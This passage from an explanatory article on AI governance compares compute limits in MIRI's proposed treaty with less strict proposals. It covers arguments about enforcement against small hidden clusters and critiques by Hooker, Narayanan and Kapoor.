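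But as the frontier advances, more organisations will own models that a covert actor could steal. Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### The dispute over low limits

If reaching a given capability takes less and less computing power, a legal limit on training has to start low or fall over time. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, conclude that it should start very low. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the treaty says that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

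The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to move all clusters above 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the limits at once in an emergency, but the two countries would have to agree within 30 days to keep the lower limits.

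Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they limit computing power instead. They leave a wide margin because nobody knows how much computing power is dangerous. They also argue that governments must act before a dangerous model exists. Barnett, who co-wrote the treaty, explains that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster able to run it, and no government could prove that it had deleted all its copies.

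Other proposals are much less strict. Koopmanschap and Barten list one that would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two that would ban it only above 10²⁷. Before allowing for staff and experiments, a ban at 10²⁷ would allow all four of the runs above. A ban at 10²⁵ would forbid all but the extremist group's, which the treaty's limit would narrowly forbid. The two proposals with the 10²⁷ ban would also regulate training above 10²⁵ FLOP and clusters above roughly 100 or 1,000 H100s, compared with the treaty's cluster limit of 16.

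One objection is that nobody could enforce such low limits. Koopmanschap and Barten support controls on hardware, but they find that as the limit falls, the search for hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail, because small sites look ordinary. The limit on further training has a similar weakness. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, sixteen H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days without exceeding the size above which inspectors monitor a site.

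Others doubt that computing is the right thing to limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. A developer can make a finished model more capable without adding to its training total by letting it work longer on each answer. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1 percent of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1 percent is just under 10²³ FLOP, so the treaty would allow fine-tuning on that scale.

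The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, arguing that governments can't stop AI from spreading because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They think drastic controls could do more harm than good, partly by concentrating AI in a few companies, and would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse. Scher and colleagues reply that defence may be much harder than attack in some fields, such as biological weapons, and that attackers may get better tools first even where defenders eventually win.

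To counter falling costs, Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research as well as training. Without such a ban, a threefold improvement each year would take two and a half years to shrink the safe cluster size from 16 chips to one. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed to 10 percent of its earlier rate, the same decline would take about 25 years. But he cites a finding that developers could have worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on fewer than eight H100s, a scale he calls effectively undetectable. Because ideas are easy to copy, a small amount of hidden research could undo much of the benefit of a ban.

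The critics are probably right that inspectors could not reliably find a group with a few hundred chips. The four cases suggest that this weakness matters less for now than it might appear, because such a group can already download a better model than it could train. The low limit would do more to restrain firms and states, whose projects are larger and involve more people. The limit would matter much more for small groups if developers stopped publishing their best models, because those groups would then have to train their own.
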